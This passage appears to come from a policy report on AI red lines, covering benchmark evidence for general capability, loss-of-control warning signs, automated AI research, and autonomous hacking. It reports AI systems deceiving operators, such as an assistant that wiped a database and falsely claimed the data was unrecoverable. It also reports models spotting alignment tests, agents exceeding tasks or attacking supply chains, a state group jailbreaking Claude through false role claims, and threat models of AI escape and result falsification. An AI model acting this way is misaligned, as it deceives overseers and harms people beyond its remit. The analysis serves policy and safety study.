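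Researchers check this by finding the single weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models. The share it captures is called the *variance explained*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) did this for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, which he scaled to have equal spread. The best average captured 90% of the variance, compared with typically 40 to 60% for tests of human intelligence.

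Other analyses find smaller shares, but one dimension dominates in all of them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds 79% on a set that includes tests of paid professional work. The research group Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, reports about half.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained |
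|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (counting one model's settings separately) | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from a set of 39 | About 50% |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because the analyses cover different tests and handle missing scores differently. Epoch AI had to estimate many of the missing scores. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories (1 means that two tests rank the models identically). A model's rank on one kind of test is therefore a good guide to its rank on a different kind.

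Some of this agreement only reflects differences in release date. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Zhu measured this effect by removing from each score whatever the release date could predict. The main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%, so much of the pattern remained. However, several factors together usually predicted scores on an unseen benchmark somewhat better than a single factor did, though the result depended on the statistical method.

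There are also signs that abilities can develop separately. Krakauer found that the main factor's share on a smaller set of four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once developers began releasing models specialised in step-by-step reasoning, though the later figure is based on only four models. Epoch AI found a weaker second dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at acting as agents on a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their overall level would suggest. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that developers get the abilities they work on and do not automatically get the others.

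Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Game-playing AI once looked contingent because AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Language models looked deep when training on ordinary web text began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

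The effect of a treaty limiting AI hacking ability depends on whether that ability can be separated from militarily useful ones, such as supply planning. If it can't, a state cannot have a better supply planner without also getting a better hacker, so the limit would hold back the planner. But if armed forces get both abilities only because they asked for both, a state could leave out the hacking. Correlations across today's models are not enough to determine which is true. Developers might find out by training one ability hard, deliberately holding another back, and measuring what happens to each.

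The benchmarks also cover little of what matters for loss of control. They mostly test knowledge, mathematics, coding and office work. A general factor in such scores is moderate evidence that an AI system's useful skills rise together, but only weak evidence that skills like evading a monitor rise too, and no evidence that bad tendencies rise with skill.

### Warning signs and haste

If loss of control came mainly from capability, one would expect lists of its warning signs to consist of capabilities. The most systematic list does not. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapted a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They propose seven indicators:

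- scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulation of people or of other AI systems;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training but is not the intended one;
- drift, the gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

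All seven are behaviours rather than things a system is able to do, so they mostly reflect its tendencies, though acquiring resources also depends on what access the operators have allowed. Recursive self-improvement appears only as a future scenario under drift. The report's warning levels also track behaviour, rising with the number and severity of incidents from behaviour seen only in laboratories to a fundamental failure of control. Yet the report quotes the US military's definition of an indicator, which covers an adversary's capability as well as its intention.

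This supports the claim that states could accept a ban without giving up much, because none would miss any of the seven behaviours. But a warning sign need not be the main source of the danger. One of the report's examples is a coding assistant that wiped a production database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. People contained the damage because the system could do little else. The same tendencies would have been much harder to contain in an AI system that could also break into other networks. The list also comes largely from closed discussions among experts, so it reflects what they thought observers should watch for, not a measurement of what causes loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that researchers have seen all seven behaviours, but that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not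 yet exist.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that armed forces could become so dependent on automation that people no longer have meaningful control. This can happen even if the AI systems have no harmful tendencies. An army's dependence grows if its leaders keep choosing to hand over tasks because they fear that a rival is doing the same.

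Companies already feel some of this pressure. Mowshowitz lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin, including an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a revision of the company's safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the revision as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company is far more effective at raising the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier. He also listed costly safety measures that Anthropic had taken anyway, so competition has not ruled out all such measures. Companies are not states, but a government that reasoned as Amodei does would hesitate to slow down alone, and might agree to do so if its rival were bound by the same rule.

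## Automated AI research and self-improvement

Competition also gives AI companies a reason to let AI do the work of building AI. In automated AI research, AI systems develop better AI with little or no human direction. Researchers call this self-improvement when the systems make themselves or their successors more capable, and recursive self-improvement when each round speeds up the next. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to rule out self-improvement without human approval and help. By 2026, AI was doing much of the work of AI development at some leading laboratories, though people were still in charge of it.

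### From writing code to training a successor

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, run the computers and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. AI has taken on these tasks roughly in order of how much judgement they need, from least to most.

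The automation of AI research began with coding. Anthropic's staff wrote nearly all their code themselves until chatbots started supplying short snippets, and from 2025 agents could edit whole files and run the code they wrote. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and tools, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive.

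The next step is running experiments towards a goal that somebody else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so the result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

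AI systems have also begun to choose which research ideas to test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

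Anthropic also tested its models' judgement in the middle of research projects. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Claude then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models had become useful for catching mistakes but were still well behind researchers at their best.

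The last step is for an AI system to train its successor without people. The system would have to decide what the next model should be good at, design and run the training, and judge whether the result was fit to use. People would no longer set the direction if the system made those decisions and they learned of them only afterwards. Anthropic had not reached that point in June, when its staff still chose which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

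It may be hard to tell, from outside an organization or even from inside it, when AI systems rather than people have begun to direct its research. A manager who reads three of the fifty experiments an AI system has proposed, then approves them all, is still formally setting the direction, so a rule that requires only "explicit human authorization" would be easy to satisfy.

### Why people could lose control

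Faster development leaves less time to notice that something has gone wrong. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) uses the term *adaptation lag* for safety measures and governments falling behind what the systems can do. The models doing the research would be ones that companies use only internally. The paper points out that the American and British AI institutes tested models before public release but, at the time of writing, had no means of tracking these internal models.

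Faster development raises the risk even if each new model is no more dangerous than the last. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that the developer's checks miss. The chance of at least one such flaw within a year is about 10% with two generations a year and about 40% with ten. Better checks could bring the risk back down, but the developer would have less time to develop them before each new generation.

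People also understand less of what they are running. Anthropic found that its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it merges. The company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. This improves quality, but one AI system is now checking another's work, and both could miss the same errors. Testing the finished model may not make up for this. METR's *Notes* also describe a November 2026 comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests, which found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looks fake.

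A flaw in one model can then pass to the next. Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI system with bad aims might do this deliberately, by planting dangerous knowledge or goals in the training data it writes, falsifying safety experiment results, or failing to report harmful behaviour when grading another model. It could also happen unintentionally. Anthropic warns that the occasional misalignment in today's models could build up from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to explain, until people are no longer in control.

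Automated research affects every term in the earlier formula, Risk = C × T × A. It raises capability, which is its purpose. It makes tendencies harder to know, because fewer people have looked at how they arose. It also needs access to training code and large amounts of computing power.

### Why a state would want it anyway

A better way of making AI improves every system that runs on AI, from satellite-image analysis to logistics and code-breaking. Anthropic also expects the skills of an automated researcher to carry over to the rest of science. A state that gave up automated AI research would therefore accept slower progress in all its other uses of AI, including those no treaty mentions.

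Self-improvement might also turn a small lead into a large one. If a country stays six months ahead of its rival while AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. With the same six-month lead, they are four times as capable if capability doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. As progress accelerates, the leader might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist, even if the rival has not slowed down.

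Leads can also shrink. Clymer and colleagues note that a thief who steals a laboratory's software could keep improving it without a large research staff. New ideas may get harder to find, and the supply of chips limits experiments however fast the researchers are. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that self-improvement would shorten the cycle of innovation from months to seconds. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation that computing power would set the pace. But a government could fear falling behind even if it doubted Goldstein's prediction, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this fear to lead states to threaten sabotage of a rival's project.

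Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, and describes a Commerce Department order to cut foreign nationals off from the company's two newest models. These episodes show that the US government already treats the most capable models as strategic assets, but neither was about automated research.

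He also argues that the American lead rests mainly on access to computing power, which China is determined to match. If so, the United States would probably lose more than China from a ban at present, because the country with more chips can run more automated researchers. China would therefore have reason to welcome a ban now and regret it later.

### The pace of AI research in late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.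 They also saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, while most of the work that people still do at Anthropic lacks them.

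If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. A model's overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the two had been contributing equally to growth and only the methods speed up, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
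2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where they matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the necessary figure up over time, perhaps to about ten.
4. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

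The agreement between the last two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra calls her estimate of ten very uncertain, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. Their median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by four, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

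The doubling has another possible explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error). Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI also found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fall in METR's estimate to 1.4 when other laboratories are included is consistent with this explanation too. METR's reasons for crediting AI instead are among the redactions, so readers have to take them largely on trust.

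OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

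A sevenfold change in one measure does not mean that AI research became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same pretraining loss, because OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. The slow early line therefore misses most of the company's progress in that period. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, goes further and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself acknowledged that the sample of unseen text was small.

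The loss data break their trend, but two broader capability indexes do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the discrepancy.

Experts disagree widely about where automated AI research is heading. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and wants a pause. The published evidence supports a moderate acceleration at Anthropic. AI is probably the main cause, but this has not been proven, and the evidence does not establish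 whether the acceleration will lead to further acceleration.

### Anthropic's call for a pause that others can check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls for lack of chips, energy or a new idea, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and Anthropic believes it is heading towards this future. In the third, AI systems build their successors by themselves, and this is the case where Anthropic is least certain how alignment would fare.

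Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and expects that it would do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in front.

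Anthropic acknowledges that this would be difficult. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could take the lead. The treaties it cites as precedents took decades of work and trust-building. Goldstein adds that Anthropic never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is unachievable without it. He also argues that no pause could be enforced without controlling the supply of chips.

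If parties have an enormous incentive to cheat on a ban, they must be giving up something useful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they lose nothing by agreeing to it. Anthropic is asking for a compensated ban, in the terms of the earlier formula, in which each side is compensated for its restraint by the other's restraint. Some suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable, since a frontier company might like rules that hold back its rivals, but that suspicion also assumes that holding back is a disadvantage.

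### Which safeguards would slow a laboratory

Clymer and colleagues propose measures short of a pause. The proposals came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts, and the paper has co-authors from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan and Tsinghua as well as from Western organisations. It sets two thresholds, intended as aids to discussion rather than as binding triggers.

A laboratory reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If Kwa is right that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, Anthropic had probably reached this threshold by mid-2026. AI agents reach the second, higher threshold when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people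 with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents may never reach the second threshold.

They propose two safeguards for each threshold, and the four would slow a laboratory by very different amounts:

- *Understanding.* Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, and should not let AI assess the safety evidence without compelling reason to trust it. This would slow a laboratory most, because human review is already a bottleneck.
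- *Detecting misuse of computing power.* Developers should be able to spot agents that start unauthorised training runs or do forbidden research. Automated monitoring would cost little time, though caps on the size of experiments would cost more.
- *Disclosure.* Developers should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from internal models. The reporting itself would hardly slow anything, but a government might respond by stepping in.
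- *Security.* Developers should be able to stop both spies and AI systems from taking their software. This would be expensive and take years, and tight access rules would hamper daily work.

A government would want most of these safeguards for its own reasons. Security protects a national lead from theft, the state learns through disclosure what its companies have built, and nobody benefits from agents that misuse expensive chips. Only the first safeguard, which deals with successors that nobody understands, directly trades speed for safety. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most of these practices need more than two years of preparation, so a laboratory that started then would not have been ready when it crossed the first threshold.

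### Banning only unsupervised self-improvement

Those who think a ban would sacrifice nothing can reasonably reply that nearly all the gains so far came from research directed by people, so a treaty could allow AI-assisted research and forbid only AI building its successor unsupervised. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, draws a similar line in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

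Such a ban would slow research only a little in 2026, but it would slow it more as AI improves. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own work. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. A research cycle might last ten days when people do everything, with one day to decide what to try, eight to write the code and run the experiment, and one to check the result. The table uses these invented durations to show how many times faster the cycle becomes when AI takes over some of the steps.

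| Who decides and checks | AI works 10 times as fast as people | AI works 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| People decide and check | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| People decide, AI checks | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| AI decides and checks | 10 | 100 |

With the slower AI, a laboratory that keeps people in both roles moves at a bit more than a third of the speed of one that removes them. With the faster AI, it moves at about a twentieth of the speed. The bottom row overstates the speed because real experiments have to wait for chips. People can also direct many experiments at once, which raises the speeds in the other rows, but they then give each experiment less attention, which weakens the supervision that the ban was meant to protect.

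The narrow ban would also leave much of the danger in place. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Adaptation lag depends on how fast capabilities grow, no matter who approves the experiments. An AI system that writes most of the code and training data can also pass on a flaw to the systems it helps build, even if people still choose the projects.

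A limit on capability itself would cover supervised research too. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. A limit based on loss alone would miss some gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Adding more measures would close some of the gaps but make the limit more burdensome.

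In automated AI research, military value and loss-of-control risk are strongly coupled, mostly directly, because taking people out of the loop both speeds up the research and makes the result hard to control. Supervision can still partly separate the speed from the risk while AI is only moderately faster than the people checking it. A government that signed a narrow ban now would give up little that its laboratories currently do. But its planners would also consider what those laboratories expect to be able to do in a year or two, when the people in the loop may be the main thing slowing them down.

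## Autonomous cyber operations

Intelligence agencies and armed forces break into foreign computer networks to steal information or damage equipment, and they defend their own networks against intruders. In an autonomous cyber operation, an AI system does most of this work. By late 2026, the best models could take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help, and the US government treated that skill as one to keep from its rivals.

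### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

An intrusion goes through roughly the same stages whoever carries it out. The attacker surveys the target's computers, looks for a flaw in the software or its settings (a vulnerability), works out a way to get in through that flaw (an exploit), and then moves from machine to machine towards whatever is worth stealing or breaking. Much of the work is reading code and trying things that mostly fail, which an AI system can do quickly, cheaply and on many targets at once.

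Defenders need much of the same skill as attackers. They search their own software for vulnerabilities and may write an exploit to see how serious a flaw is before fixing it. But an attacker can use an exploit immediately, while a patch protects a machine only once it is installed.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compare AI with fuzzers, which are programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared when they first appeared, but defenders now rely on them to secure widely used software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, though they think attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

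### How hacking skill could help an AI system escape control

An AI system evading its operators would need computers to run on, a copy of itself on them, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. It could get all three by breaking into other people's machines. In the formula Risk = C × T × A, hacking skill raises both the ability to escape (C) and the chance that an attempt succeeds (A), because many of the safeguards around an AI system are software. Hacking skill would also give rogue agents some of the means that METR found they lacked.

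Skill alone does not make a system try to escape, but there is also some evidence about T. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The incident prompted the changes described in the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In September the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Those attacks took place in simulations, so they are only moderate evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by GPT-6 Astra, whether from misuse or misalignment.

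### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

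The operators got around Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and made a few other decisions: whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

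Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded this need as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, so the advance came from using AI to coordinate them.

This account comes only from Anthropic, which could see only what its own model did, and the 80 to 90% figure is an estimate. But if Anthropic is right about who was behind the operation, a state valued this autonomy enough to use a foreign company's model even though the company could monitor its use, and eventually did. An agency running an equally good model on its own computers would not have taken that risk.

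### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too capable at hacking to release widely at first. The company had asked models to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit in the morning.

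Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at repairing flaws. This is a concrete example of a specific skill improving along with general ability, a link that benchmark correlations can only suggest.

An AI company has a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, but outside tests support most of the claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on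 "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Anthropic gave access first to defenders, through Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations used the model to search their own software, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The paper also announced access for about 150 more organisations. Repairs were slower, and in April software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself had found with the model. Until a flaw is repaired, an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit it,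 which is why Anthropic wanted defenders to start early.

### Hacking ability in late 2026

The strongest measurement so far dates from 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every run they completed, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

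The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. This matters little for estimating military value, because a state that built or commissioned its own model would not include safeguards against its own operations. Thesis9 points out two limits that matter more: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

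*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Spy agencies care a great deal about staying hidden, so the large improvement in breaking into systems overstates the gain in military value. An AI system trying to stay out of its operator's reach would also need to evade detection.

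Progress has still been fast. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth each year. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

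### What the US government did in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order to strengthen American cyber defence with AI. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave government departments 30 days to prioritise defending their own networks and to form a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. It also directed departments to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

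The order also gives the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, a role in the release of new models. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. It presents advanced AI as a source of national strength and does not mention loss of control.

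Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway, under export-control law. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

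Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The narrower, immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this exposed no special ability, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

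The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

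Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis as novel. For years the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the letter, and a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). The letter may therefore reflect alarm more than settled policy. But the government acted as if it wanted the capability for itself and wanted to deny it to rivals. Lutnick tried to keep such models from foreigners without asking Anthropic to stop building them, and the first users to get Mythos 5 back were American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure.

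### A ban on uncontrolled release

The Global Call's sample red lines include a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of cyber-offensive agents. A state's cyber command could still build, test, hold in reserve and use such agents, as long as someone stayed in control.

The operators of the 2025 campaign would probably have complied with the clause, since people picked the targets and approved the main steps. A government that signed it could still run the same kind of operation against 300 targets instead of 30.

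The clause would rule out an agent that copies itself from network to network without limit. It might also rule out sending an agent into a military network disconnected from the internet, where its operators could not monitor or recall it. Losing that option would matter militarily, because such networks can hold an enemy's most valuable systems. But a lenient reading would permit such an operation if the operators first programmed the agent to stay within certain machines and delete itself after a week.

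"Release" could also mean publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall a model after that. In 2025, these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by six to ten months, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute later found smaller gaps, but cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps. On this reading, the clause would burden a cyber command far less than it could burden companies that publish capable models and countries that rely on them.

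It is unclear whether the clause covers accidents, such as when agents that nobody had deliberately released overstepped their tasks in tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. If such accidents count as violations, a government cannot comply just by deciding to, but excluding them would leave out the cases most like loss of control. Under the lenient readings, F (the value a state forgoes) is close to zero for a cyber command, and the clause barely reduces the danger.

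### A ban on the capability

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted a stricter ban, under which no AI system would be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The two bans would affect a cyber command very differently.

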